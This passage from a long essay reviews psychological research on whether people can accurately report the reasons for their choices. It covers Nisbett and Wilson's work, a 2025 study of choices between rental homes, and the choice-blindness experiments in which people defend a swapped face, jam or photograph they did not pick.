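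- **Sensitivity.** People should have good conditions for retrieving what they know, including the same cues that they had when choosing.

Critics think the stocking study fails on relevance because it asked shoppers about position, which probably wasn't what triggered their choice. The study also looks weak on reliability, because some shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid seeming foolish.

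The criteria also raise doubts about some evidence from professionals. Thirteen stockbrokers rated the importance of eight kinds of information, and researchers estimated from the brokers' judgments how much weight each kind had carried. The correlation between stated and estimated weights was only 0.34. Newell and Shanks reply that each broker gave his weights once, at the end, while the estimates drew on his whole series of judgments. The artificial cases in such studies can also make a reasonable report look mistaken. A doctor may treat excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable warning signs, since they usually occur together. If researchers invent patients who have one without the other, he may rely sometimes on one and sometimes on the other, and then rate both as very important. The statistical analysis will show only moderate reliance on each.

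People are sometimes better at recognizing how they judge than at describing it. Harries and colleagues had general practitioners make prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, they showed each doctor twelve bar charts of the weight different doctors had given to information about the patients, as estimated from their decisions, and asked them to pick the three closest to their own. Doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, against 25% by chance. Because the charts were based on the doctors' decisions, remembering what they had once said about themselves wouldn't have been enough.

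Prompting in generous tests helps people retrieve what they know, but it also helps them guess. The four criteria don't fully remove this weakness. In the word-pair study, direct questions helped students guess, which led them to over-report the influence of some prompts.

Newell and Shanks conclude from their wider review that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Some commentators on their article disagreed, and in their response Shanks and Newell reject the starting assumption that all decision making is unconscious unless researchers prove otherwise. That seems fair, but for someone deciding whether to believe a particular reason, the burden of proof matters less than how often reasons of that kind are wrong.

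### Comparing choosers with observers

In Nisbett and Bellows's job applicant study, participants were no better than observers at saying what had influenced their judgments. Smith and Miller argue that the study used inappropriate statistical tests, and that their reanalysis gives clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes.

Even without a reanalysis, correlations across only five facts are weak evidence. If we treat the five as a random sample of possible facts, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation for sympathy, 0.14, runs from about −0.85 to 0.91, a range that includes both near-perfect insight and reports that run opposite to the actual effects. Averages also hide differences between people. Participants as a group might overstate how much the spilled coffee mattered, while the women it influenced most also reported the most influence. Their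 individual reports would then contain information that the group averages miss.

Later experiments gave choosers an advantage over observers more often than Nisbett and Wilson's account would suggest. Newell and Shanks cite three from the 1980s in which participants' reports were more accurate than observers' predictions. Johansson and colleagues, discussing some of the same literature, say the debate had stalled because nobody could separate all the factors that might influence a report.

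The accuracy of people's reports doesn't reliably show whether they have introspective access to the causes of their judgments. Beauvois and Cambon (1997) returned to Nisbett and Bellows's question with two groups, one that formed an impression of a person and one that memorized the information. In the memorizing group, people's reports matched the effects the experimenters observed. Beauvois and Cambon think this was probably because these people had used causal theories to make their judgments. If you judge someone by asking what a clumsy person is generally like, you can later use the same theory to explain your judgment correctly, without introspective access. White argued more generally that researchers can't assume a simple relationship between access and accuracy, and he thought that refining the tests further would probably be pointless.

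### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) revived the comparison in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, using a design that avoids several of these problems. Each chooser made many choices, so the researchers could estimate what influenced that person instead of comparing groups. After exclusions, the five studies included 1,144 Americans, of whom 723 made choices and 421 observed someone else's.

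Deciders, the participants who made the choices, saw two rental homes at a time in a table of nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They had to wait seven seconds before choosing, and they made 100 choices. In one study the options were real films, described by attributes such as plot and dialogue, and deciders had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had picked. The researchers told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

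To recover the weights, the researchers fitted models to each person's choices. In the standard model, the value of home A is the weighted sum

V(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + … + w₉x₉(A),

where each x is the home's score on an attribute and each w, between −1 and 1, is how much that attribute counts for the person. The probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B)))),

where β measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value. If someone keeps giving up a good kitchen for a quieter street, the model will assign more weight to traffic than to kitchens.

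People also take shortcuts. They may decide by a single attribute, count every attribute they care about equally, or note only which home is better on each attribute, ignoring by how much. Combined with the standard method, these shortcuts give six methods. Only 40% of deciders used the standard method, which earlier researchers had assumed everyone used. Researchers who assume this can mistake someone who uses a simple rule for someone who doesn't know her own weights. When Morris and colleagues tried their procedure on simulated deciders, it usually identified the right shortcuts and recovered the weights almost perfectly.

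After choosing, deciders rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had used, and named the one they had used most. They also read descriptions of the three shortcuts and said how well each fitted them. The researchers then correlated each person's reported weights with the weights estimated from their choices.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
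|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and recovered weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Same, for the three most heavily weighted attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Deciders who reported the right method (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People knew which considerations had mattered to them much better than they knew how they had combined them. In each study, more than half of the people making the decisions got at least part of their method wrong, although their accuracy was still well above chance.

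The high average correlations for homes are partly due to people who used a single attribute. They made up around half of the deciders in the two home studies, but only 15% in the film study. If a woman always chooses the larger home, size has a weight of one and the other eight attributes have weights of zero, so she only has to report that she used size to get a correlation of 1. She does know how she chose, but this takes little self-knowledge. The task may also have encouraged such rules, since few people want to weigh nine attributes in each of a hundred hypothetical choices. Leaving these people out lowers the average correlations only slightly, but in the first home study it lowers another measure, the standardized relationship between reported and recovered weights across deciders, from 0.65 to 0.44. So people who weighed several attributes also knew a good deal about their weights,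 though the headline figures of 0.80 and 0.86 slightly overstate people's self-knowledge.

The observers had a better chance of being accurate than those in Nisbett and Bellows's study, who never saw the applicant's file. Morris and colleagues showed each observer all 100 of one decider's choices. They also paid observers more for describing the decider's weights and method accurately, while deciders earned nothing extra for accuracy. Deciders were still more accurate. Observers' average correlations were roughly 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the deciders'. Deciders were also 24% to 35% more likely to report the correct method.

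This is strong evidence that deciders knew something observers couldn't work out from the choices or from general ideas about what people want, but weaker evidence that they introspected. A woman may know before she sees any homes that she hates traffic, choose accordingly, and later report what she already knew. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of such prior knowledge, but observers did no better when they resembled their decider demographically, and deciders with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. They think prior knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but agree that these findings don't rule it out. For someone trying to learn the woman's values, it hardly matters which account is right, because either way she has correctly reported what she cares about.

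The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by only three of them. Senior faculty were the furthest off, at 0.32. On average, the experts also predicted that 36% of people would report the correct method, which was almost exactly right, so they weren't just pessimistic about self-knowledge in general.

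People's accuracy about their own choices ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured, including reasoning ability and how much insight people thought they had into themselves, reliably predicted who would be accurate. This gives some support to Premise 2, that speakers and listeners can't tell good reports from bad ones.

### Listed attributes and unsuspected influences

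Nisbett and Wilson could accept much of this, since they expected people to be accurate about salient and plausible causes. Morris and colleagues gave people a table of nine sensible reasons to prefer a home and asked about those nine. Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that nobody would suspect, such as a word pair or an item's position on a table. But their account doesn't predict the gap between deciders and observers. If people explain themselves using only shared theories, a paid observer who has watched every choice should do about as well as the decider.

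Influences like those in the stocking study could have gone unnoticed in the home studies. Morris and colleagues randomly varied which home appeared on which side, and excluded deciders who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. Their models had a weight for each of the nine attributes but none for position, and nobody asked the deciders about position. A decider who slightly favoured the home on the right could therefore have reported all nine weights correctly and still been unaware of the bias.

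So Premise 1 holds for some kinds of causes and not for others. People often miss influences they have no reason to suspect, and may then credit something more respectable. They can be quite accurate about considerations they have weighed repeatedly and that someone has listed for them. The experiments don't show how everyday choices divide between these two cases. As Morris and colleagues point out, most real choices don't come with the options laid out in a table, and an attribute may be harder to report when nobody has named it. A tenant at a viewing, for example, sees the size of the rooms, the afternoon light and the agent's manner, but nobody lists these for her afterwards.

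The two kinds of influence can also work together. Morris and colleagues mention that subtle visual cues can change how people choose between options with several attributes, and suggest testing whether people can report the change. If such a cue made someone give more weight to kitchens, she might correctly say that she had cared about the kitchen but not know why it had mattered so much that day.

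## Choice blindness: giving reasons for a choice one did not make

In the word-pair study, Nisbett and Wilson knew that the prompts had influenced some of the students, but not which ones. A team at Lund University in Sweden avoided this problem with a card trick. They let people choose between two things, secretly handed them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it.

With a swap like this, the experimenter only needs to know that the participant did not choose the item she received. He doesn't need to influence her choice or know what caused it. If she explains her choice by a feature that only the received item has, that feature can't be the reason for her actual choice. People usually didn't report that they had received the wrong item and went on to give reasons for choosing it, which the Lund team called "choice blindness".

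### The face experiment

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, told 120 people they were in a study of choice and facial attractiveness. The experimenter held up two black-and-white photographs of women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. On swap trials, each photograph had a second card hidden behind it, showing the other woman. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, using his sleeve to cover the card the participant had already seen. About two seconds after the faces went out of sight, the participant picked up the card and explained why they had chosen that woman.

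Each participant saw 15 pairs, and the experimenter made the swap on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth. He also asked for reasons on three trials without a swap, for comparison. Participants knew that he would sometimes ask for reasons, but not when.

The researchers gave participants two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked to look at the faces. The swapped pairs were fairly similar for some participants (independent judges rated them 5.7 on average on a 10-point similarity scale) and less similar for others (3.4).

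The analysis excluded two participants who noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 118 people and 354 swaps. Participants detected 46 of the swaps (13%) at the time. They detected more when they had unlimited time to look, but even with unlimited time and the less similar faces, they detected no more than 27% at the time. Overall, the similarity of the faces made no difference to detection.

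Some sources report that participants detected 13% of the swaps, and others report about 26%. The lower figure covers concurrent detection, meaning any sign at the time that something had gone wrong. The higher figure adds swaps that participants identified in an interview afterwards. The interviewer asked increasingly pointed questions, then revealed the trick and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed something pick out the photographs they suspected. The 26% is a generous count because the researchers counted a swap as possibly detected even if the participant also picked out photographs that had not been swapped. If the researchers had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, they would have added only one detection to the 46 concurrent ones.

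Both figures also include swaps that people caught because catching an earlier one had made them suspicious. In an earlier computer version with five swaps, participants detected 32% of them, but the rate fell to 20% when the researchers excluded every trial after a person's first detection. In another version, the researchers tracked participants' eyes and found that they had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, so a failure to look does not explain the unreported swaps.

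### Reasons for the wrong face

The swap proves a stated reason wrong only in some cases. In one of the team's examples, a participant says "I chose her because I love blondes" after choosing a dark-haired woman. She may well love blondes, but that can't be why she chose a dark-haired woman. She must have taken this reason from the photograph in her hand, whatever she remembers of her original choice.

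Other people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen. For example, someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman might say that he chose her because she smiled. Johansson and colleagues treat such answers as unquestionably truthful. The answers at least show that a person's stated reasons can reflect his original choice even when he accepts the wrong photograph.

Many answers fit either woman. A participant who says "she has a nice face" may be remembering what they thought when they chose, describing the photograph in front of them, or saying what people usually say about faces. The researchers suspect that many such answers are confabulated, because participants gave them while looking at a face they had rejected, but we can't tell from the words alone. To avoid reading too much into an answer, the researchers classed it as specific to one face only if all three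 raters agreed.

The researchers also compared the reasons for swapped faces with those for faces people had chosen. Raters who did not know which were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Participants did not laugh more on swap trials or fail to give a reason more often. They did question their own motives more often, but only in 5% of the answers.

In 2006, Johansson and colleagues collected a larger set of answers and compared the wording directly, because a team that chooses which qualities to rate might choose the wrong ones. Eighty participants each gave reasons for six choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped, making 480 reports. Participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. After removing the reports on detected swaps and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 reports about real choices and 163 about swapped ones. Half the participants answered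 briefly, in 20 words on average. The experimenter encouraged the others to keep talking for up to a minute, and they averaged 97 words.

Participants' reasons for choosing a face read much like the reasons they gave for a swapped face they had not chosen. One participant praised the "nice eyes" and "neat haircut" of a woman she had actually chosen. Another said of a swapped face that "it's a generous nose too".

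To find signs that a reason was invented, the researchers counted hedges such as "I suppose", pauses of more than half a second, and features that linguists associate with lying, such as avoiding the word "I". They also measured how varied and compact the language was, in case people found it harder to justify a choice they hadn't made. Of more than 30 measures, two differed significantly between real and swapped choices, and only in the longer reports. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of those about swapped ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. With that many tests, chance alone should produce one or two such results, and neither difference appeared in the reports from 2005.

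They also used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that places words close together if they tend to occur in similar contexts. The researchers used a million words of Swedish text to place words in a 150-dimensional space, then gave each report the average position of its words. They measured the distance between the average report about a real choice and the average report about a swapped one, and compared it with the distances they got by sorting reports into two groups at random. This method could have revealed a difference in meaning that nobody had thought to look for, but its results were much like those of the word counts.

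The word counts alone showed more than 20 significant differences between what men and women said about the faces. This makes it less likely that the methods were too crude to detect a large difference between what people said about real and swapped choices.

### Jam, tea and other choices

The neuroscientists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected in a commentary that people are unlikely to care much which of two strangers is more attractive. Johansson and colleagues accepted that the choice was not especially important, but pointed out that people make such judgments all the time. They also described a new study in a local supermarket, where shoppers compared two jams and two teas, said which they preferred, then tried it again and explained why. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic with food and drink, reports that the experimenters swapped the jams by using double-ended pots, so turning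 one upside down gave the shopper the other jam.

Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the two products were very different, such as spicy cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or teas that smelled of sweet mango and liquorice, they detected no more than a fifth at the time and fewer than half in total. The shoppers were tasting or smelling the wrong product when they explained why they preferred it. They had also chosen between ordinary goods of the kind people buy, unlike the identical stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study.

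Other researchers have reported choice blindness for voices and for things judged by touch. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applied the method to financial choices and made some participants alert to cheating beforehand. It also timed each decision, as a rough measure of care, and tested participants' memory, attitude to risk and financial sophistication. *Choice Blindness in a Military Setting* (2026) examined the effect in applied military contexts. Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, in *(Choice) Blind Justice*, review studies of eyewitness memory, suspect identification and false confessions, where accepting someone else's version of one's earlier answer could have serious consequences. Researchers have also shown people reversed versions of their moral and political answers, and of their judgments of text written by AI.

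### Replications and detection rates

Researchers outside Lund have repeatedly found that people fail to report swaps. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), working in Singapore, described the effect as replicated across various domains. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found it again in three experiments, though participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable. The basic observation is much better replicated than the stocking interviews.

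Detection rates for swaps are far less consistent. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people chose between neutral faces in one block and between sad faces in another. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) discusses pedestrians who picked someone out of a lineup and then saw a different person presented as their selection. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), psychologists at the University of Tübingen asked 41 people to judge which of two colour photographs had scored higher in a photography contest. Using a computer rather than sleight of hand, they showed people the rejected photograph for five seconds before asking for an explanation.

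| Study | Material | Detected at the time | Detected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | Women's faces | 13% | 26% |
| Johansson and colleagues, supermarket | Most distinct jams and teas | 20% at most | Under 50% |
| *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* | Neutral faces | Not separated | 34% |
| *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* | Sad faces | Not separated | 18% |
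| Sauerland | People in a lineup | – | 60% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness* | Colour photographs | 56% | 92% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the lineup figures are shares of participants and most of the others are shares of swaps. The number of swaps also affects detection. The Tübingen team used eight per person, and people reported more of them as the experiment went on. Only 10 of the 41 participants (24%) objected to the first swap, which is much closer to the Lund results. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, where the experimenters altered people's ratings of how sympathetic someone was, detection rose from 35% for the first change to 47% for the third.

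Detection also seems to depend on age and material. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents detected about 10% of swaps at the time and more than half when asked later. Younger children detected 51% at the time in a separate experiment with toys. Whether the choice was relevant to the participant made no reliable difference.

The most serious disagreement is over what people remember. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom tested people's memory after swapping the patterns or faces they had chosen, and found that they often remembered the substitute as their own choice. In Tübingen, by contrast, participants later identified 84% of the swaps, including most of those they had let pass. Some people evidently notice a swap and say nothing, so a failure to report one doesn't prove that the person missed it, and a reason given for the wrong photograph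 isn't always a sincere mistake.

### What similar wording can establish

Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is that neither speakers nor listeners can tell inaccurate reports from accurate ones. In the Lund studies, raters thought that participants sounded as certain about swapped faces as about real choices. Among participants who had detected none of the swaps, 84% still said that they would have noticed if someone had switched the faces.

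The evidence about what listeners could detect comes from a failure to find differences in wording, which doesn't prove that there are none. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge this, although they say they had expected huge differences. The size of their sample gives a rough idea of what they might have missed. For both the short and the long reports, they compared about 115 answers about real choices with about 80 about swapped ones. That gave them around an 80% chance of finding a given cue if it would let a listener sort the reports correctly 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. So no single cue that they measured is likely to help much. A listener might still do better by combining several weak cues, as lie-detection software does. Such software classifies 60% to 65% of statements correctly from their wording, while untrained people do little better than chance. Johansson and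 colleagues doubted that anyone could build a similar program for their reports.

The 2006 comparison also leaves out every swap that participants detected. If people who sense that something is wrong hesitate or give odd explanations, the researchers may have removed the reports that were easiest to tell apart from reasons for real choices. The result applies only to reasons people give for swaps they did not report, and participants reported more than a quarter of the swaps.

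A harder problem is that nobody knows which of the reports were accurate. The reports about real choices concern the right face, but the reasons in them could still be wrong. What the similarity means depends on how many were:

- If most reasons for real choices were accurate and most reasons for swapped ones were invented, accurate and invented reasons sound alike. This would support Premise 2.
- If people invented most of their reasons in both cases, the similarity tells us nothing about how accurate reasons sound. It would instead support Premise 3, that everyday justifications come from the same process as the mistaken ones.
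- If many people on swap trials were remembering their original reasons, we would expect the reports to be similar, and neither premise gains anything.

Johansson and colleagues find the last possibility strained, because the reasons often matched the swapped face so well. It is plainly false of the person who said she loved blondes, but it could be true of some of the vague answers. The team could not sort the reports about real choices in the same way, because in those cases the participant was holding the face she had chosen. In their reply to Moore and Haggard, they claimed only that people may sometimes confabulate when they introspect about some decisions.

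Premise 2 therefore has good support for short, casual explanations that a listener judges by their wording alone. The studies don't show whether it also holds when someone explains a long deliberation, or when the listener knows the speaker well. People who justified a swapped face often described that face correctly, so a reason can fit the item and still have had nothing to do with the choice. This means the tenant's friend can't find out why she took the flat by measuring its distance from her office.

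## Why people let the swap pass

A participant who explains why she chose a photograph she actually rejected may not have noticed the swap, or she may have noticed and seen no point in arguing. The difference matters for Premise 2, which covers speakers as well as listeners. Her explanation misleads the experimenter in both cases, but it misleads her only if she missed the swap.

### Weak preferences and poor attention

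Perhaps she never had much of a preference. She may find two strangers' faces about equally appealing, point at one because the experimenter asked her to choose, and be just as happy to receive the other. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that some people in the Tübingen experiments talked about their choices this way. One called a choice between two similar photographs "a 50:50 decision". People were more likely to object to a swap if they had felt confident about their choice. In a second experiment, with women's faces, they objected more often when the two faces differed more in attractiveness.

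If weak preferences explained everything, Premise 2 would hold only for choices that people barely cared about. Their reasons would still be wrong, because someone who picked a face more or less at random didn't pick it for the eyes, but they would be wrong about very little. The Tübingen researchers cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps. Money made no difference, though. Some of the people judging photographs could improve their chances in a raffle for €50 coupons by answering correctly, and they reported no more swaps than the others. (They may have had little room to try harder, since even the others rated their motivation at 5.6 out of 7.)

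People may also miss a swap because they pay too little attention. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, tested this online with 200 people. They chose between faces, then saw the face they had supposedly chosen and picked the feature that had mattered most. Eight of these faces were swaps, and participants could press a button to say they preferred the other face. Half knew there would be swaps and had been told to catch them. They still missed 24% of the swaps, while people who had no warning missed 58%.

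A warning therefore prevented more than half of the misses, which weakens Premise 2, because people can avoid many of these mistakes by looking out for them. But the warned participants had been asked to report swaps, so they had no reason to keep quiet about one. Unless they were clicking carelessly, they didn't notice the swaps they failed to report. People without a warning presumably failed to notice at least as many, so about two-fifths of their misses (24 out of 58) were probably swaps they didn't notice. The rest could be any mixture of swaps they didn't notice and swaps they noticed but didn't mention.

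### What people remember

Forgetting is the obvious explanation for ignorance, and *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* tested it directly. In this study, 88 people, most of them psychology students, rated how sympathetic they found 20 women's faces, from 1 to 10. They then saw each face again with its rating, and wrote down their reasons for ten of the ratings. The experimenters had shifted three of those ten by three points, raising low ratings and lowering high ones. Participants objected to 107 of the 264 shifts, or 41%, and let the other 59% pass. (The paper's abstract has this the wrong way round and gives 41% as the share that people missed.)

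After the participants filled in questionnaires, the experimenters told them about the alterations and asked them to recall their original ratings. They gave the altered rating on only 3% of the altered trials. They came within one point of their original rating on about 85% of those trials, and within one point of the altered rating on about 10%. They recalled their exact original rating 46% of the time, whether or not the experimenters had altered it.

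So most people still had the information they needed to notice that something was wrong. They may have been rating the faces afresh instead of remembering, but in that case their opinions of the faces were fairly stable, which counts against the idea that they had no real preference. The alterations did affect their answers, which tended to drift towards the altered number and were on average 0.53 points from the original rating, compared with 0.27 on unaltered trials. Forgetting may also partly explain why people missed alterations. They recalled their exact rating on 52% of the trials where they had objected and 43% of those where they hadn't, but the study was too small to show whether a difference of that size is real.

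These results suggest that people often remember what they chose but don't consult the memory, so they could catch some of their false reasons if someone gave them cause to check. Their confidence would also be some guide, because people who felt surer of a recalled rating were closer to the original. But these results don't show whether people remember why they answered as they did.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the Lund face experiment with 30 management and engineering students, but tried to get them to consult their memories. After one swap per student, the experimenter laid the photograph face down and interviewed the student about the choice for 17 to 45 minutes. The experimenter asked students to return in their minds to the moment they saw the two faces, then describe what they looked at and what happened next.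 The experimenter never asked why they had chosen the face, because the researchers think this question prompts people to justify themselves instead of remembering. After the interview, the student turned the photograph over.

Students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% without one, even though the interview kept the photograph out of sight for far longer than the usual two seconds. These totals include swaps that students identified only under questioning at the end. They may therefore overstate the interview's effect, because someone guessing which photographs were false might name the one they had discussed for half an hour. Immediate objections, which avoid this problem, rose from 10% to 32%, but there were only 13 of them. The interviewer also knew which photographs were false, although the researchers say they checked that the questions revealed nothing about the faces.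 The paper is also slightly inconsistent about the number of trials.

Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable, because they rested on good memories of the moment. The detection rates don't show this, since a student can remember which face she picked and still be wrong about what made her pick it. The researchers suggest a better check, comparing what people say about where they looked with recordings of their eye movements.

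In the interviews, students had decided by ruling out the face they liked less in 9 of the 18 choices that the researchers could classify in this respect. The question "why did you choose her?" tends to hide this, because a student who chooses that way may have no particular reason in favour of the face they took and will have to find one if asked.

### Trust and politeness

People may remember their choice and still accept the photograph in front of them. Cards don't normally change while lying on a table, but people often misremember, so a participant who trusts the experimenter could reasonably conclude that her own memory is wrong. The three experiments in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* tested whether people report more swaps when they have less reason to trust the experimenter.

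In the first experiment, 77 students chose between women's faces on a computer and gave their reasons by clicking on a feature, such as the eyes. Another button let them say that they had chosen the other card. After the first of three swaps, some of the students saw a fake Windows error and went for help. An actor came and either dealt with the problem confidently or admitted that he wasn't really up to it. Of the students who met the incompetent helper, 44% reported the next swap, compared with 11% of those who met the competent one and 13% of a control group who saw no error. The groups' reporting rates had differed little before the error, and by the last swap the control group's rate had caught up.

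In the next experiment, the actor posed as a fellow participant in the waiting room and gave 41 students either a high or a low opinion of the laboratory. A quarter of those with a low opinion reported the first swap, and none of those with a high opinion did. The last experiment, with 442 people online, varied only a welcome message about the experimenters' experience, and it had a smaller effect. In both experiments, the difference disappeared by the later swaps. Vogel found that among people who had no warning, the later the first swap came, the less likely they were to catch it, as we would expect if trials without a swap build trust.

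Distrust may have made people better at noticing swaps, or just more willing to object. People who doubted the experimenters also objected more often to photographs that nobody had swapped (2.9% versus 0.4% in the waiting-room experiment, and 3.9% versus 2.4% online), which suggests that they had lowered their threshold for objecting. The researchers think these people mainly came to expect more errors, but can't rule out that they felt more comfortable objecting.

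If trust explains why people don't object, then they are sincerely wrong about their reasons, as Premise 2 supposes. But this is because someone they had grounds to trust gave them false evidence about their own choice. That doesn't happen when a friend asks a tenant why she rented her flat, since the friend hasn't misled her about which flat she chose.

A polite participant knows that the photograph is wrong but doesn't want to accuse anyone, so she gives her listener a reason she doesn't believe. Politeness towards someone in the room can't explain why most swaps go unreported, because people who only had to click a button also let most of them pass, including people online who never met an experimenter. Researchers have also mostly failed to find a link between missing swaps and a general tendency to comply or seek approval.

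### Noticing and saying nothing

People may also notice a swap and keep quiet for reasons other than politeness. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* tried to find out how often this happens by asking people afterwards which pictures they thought had been swapped and by measuring their pupils, which widen in response to surprise.

Each participant looked at the picture they had supposedly chosen while an eye tracker recorded one of their pupils, and then explained the choice. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, told them about the swaps, and asked them to mark, on a sheet of all 30 pairs, the ones they thought had been swapped. A second group judged black-and-white photographs of women's faces, like those in the original Lund experiment, instead of colour photographs.

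| | Colour photographs | Women's faces |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps marked on the sheet afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unreported swaps marked afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Other pairs wrongly marked as swaps | 3% | 9% |
| Wider pupils on unreported swaps that people marked afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| Wider pupils on swaps that people neither reported nor marked | Not reliably | Yes |

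The experiment with colour photographs gives strong evidence that people noticed swaps and said nothing. Thirty of the 41 people brought up the swaps before the researchers revealed them. Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", but still gave reasons for choosing the picture. People who objected to only some swaps usually said they had at first thought they had pressed the wrong key.

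The researchers pool the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they let pass. The rate was much higher for photographs (83%) than for faces (29%). Some of the 29% were probably guesses, because people often marked pairs of faces that nobody had swapped.

Marking a pair afterwards doesn't prove that someone noticed the swap at the time, either. A person who had noticed nothing could look at the sheet, remember explaining the photograph on the left, realize she much prefers the one on the right, and infer that the photographs had been swapped. The researchers list this kind of inference as a limitation of their study.

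### What a wider pupil shows

The pupil measurements seem to avoid this problem, because the eye tracker took them before anyone spoke. People's pupils were wider when they saw a swapped picture than one they had chosen, and the difference was about the same whether they objected or said nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* calls the results "conclusive evidence" of covert detection, meaning that people knew about the swap and didn't report it.

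A person's pupils can respond to a mismatch that the person isn't aware of. Pupils widen with mental effort as well as with surprise. An earlier eye-tracking study also found wider pupils on swaps that participants didn't report, which the researchers attributed to effort without awareness.

The results for faces make that explanation hard to dismiss. The Tübingen researchers had predicted that pupils would not widen on swaps that were neither reported nor marked afterwards, because these were the swaps people had most likely missed. With faces, pupils widened about as much on those swaps (0.53 in standardized units) as on reported ones (0.52). Either people had noticed nearly every swap and forgotten many of them by the end of the session, or their pupils widened whether or not they noticed the swap.

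We can't tell from the measurements which of these is right. The researchers could use them to tell swapped trials from unswapped ones 61% to 66% of the time, but did no better than chance at telling which swaps people had reported, and we would expect that under either explanation. A simpler possibility is that people's pupils differ on swap trials just because they are seeing the picture they rejected, which they probably like less and may have studied less.

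The researchers reply that nearly everyone said afterwards they had noticed the swaps, and that many had commented on them during the experiment. This is a good argument for the colour photographs, but it rests on what people said and remembered, so the pupil measurements add little to it. The argument is weaker for the faces, because only 11 of 20 people mentioned those swaps before the researchers revealed them, although everyone who answered the question later claimed to have noticed.

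Brain scans are another reason to doubt that people secretly notice every swap. Vogel scanned 57 people during a similar task with faces. When they detected a swap, activity rose in regions associated with monitoring rewards, predicting sensations and reasoning. When they missed one, no region became more active. That would be surprising if they had noticed the swap and kept quiet, though a scan can easily miss a weak response.

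### Fluent reasons, with or without ignorance

Ignorance of the swap seems to explain much of why people let swaps of strangers' faces pass, but little of why they let swaps of distinctive photographs pass. Vogel's results with warned participants suggest that at least two-fifths of missed face swaps reflect ignorance. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, people failed to mark 71% of the swapped faces that they had let pass, but only 17% of the swapped photographs. These figures are rough and come from computer experiments. The balance could differ in the Lund studies, where the sleight of hand gives people stronger grounds for blaming their own memory and makes it more awkward to object.

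People who notice a swap and keep quiet still have to say something when asked for their reasons. Of the ten people who never objected to a swapped photograph, eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. If they knew it was the wrong picture, they were going along with what they took to be the task, not confabulating. Swati, in Bortolotti's example, similarly heard "why?" as a request for good reasons. But they could do this on the spot, and the Lund team found almost no difference in wording between reasons for swapped faces and reasons for real choices.

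Covert detection therefore helps only with the part of Premise 2 that concerns speakers. If people often notice swaps, they know more about their own choices than the Lund results suggested. Listeners are no better off, and may be worse off, because a speaker can easily give an ordinary-sounding reason for a choice she knows she didn't make.

People who don't notice a swap can't be remembering why they chose something they turned down, so their reasons must come from somewhere else. Vogel used the same brain scans to compare people silently explaining swaps they had missed with people explaining real choices. Explaining a missed swap produced more activity in regions that people use to work out what others are thinking, and in regions linked to checking memories. No region was more active for real choices. Vogel takes this to mean that people interpret themselves in both cases and have to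 work harder at it after a swap. That would support Premise 3, that everyday justifications come from the same process as mistaken ones. But people who suspected a trick and kept quiet would also have been wondering what the experimenter was thinking.

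## Moral and political opinions defended after being reversed

Someone who explains why she chose a photograph she had turned down may not care much about either face. The sceptical argument is about values, so it matters whether people will also defend moral and political opinions they don't hold. The Lund team tested this by secretly reversing people's answers on questionnaires. Similar experiments followed in Argentina and on questions about religion.

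### The self-altering questionnaire

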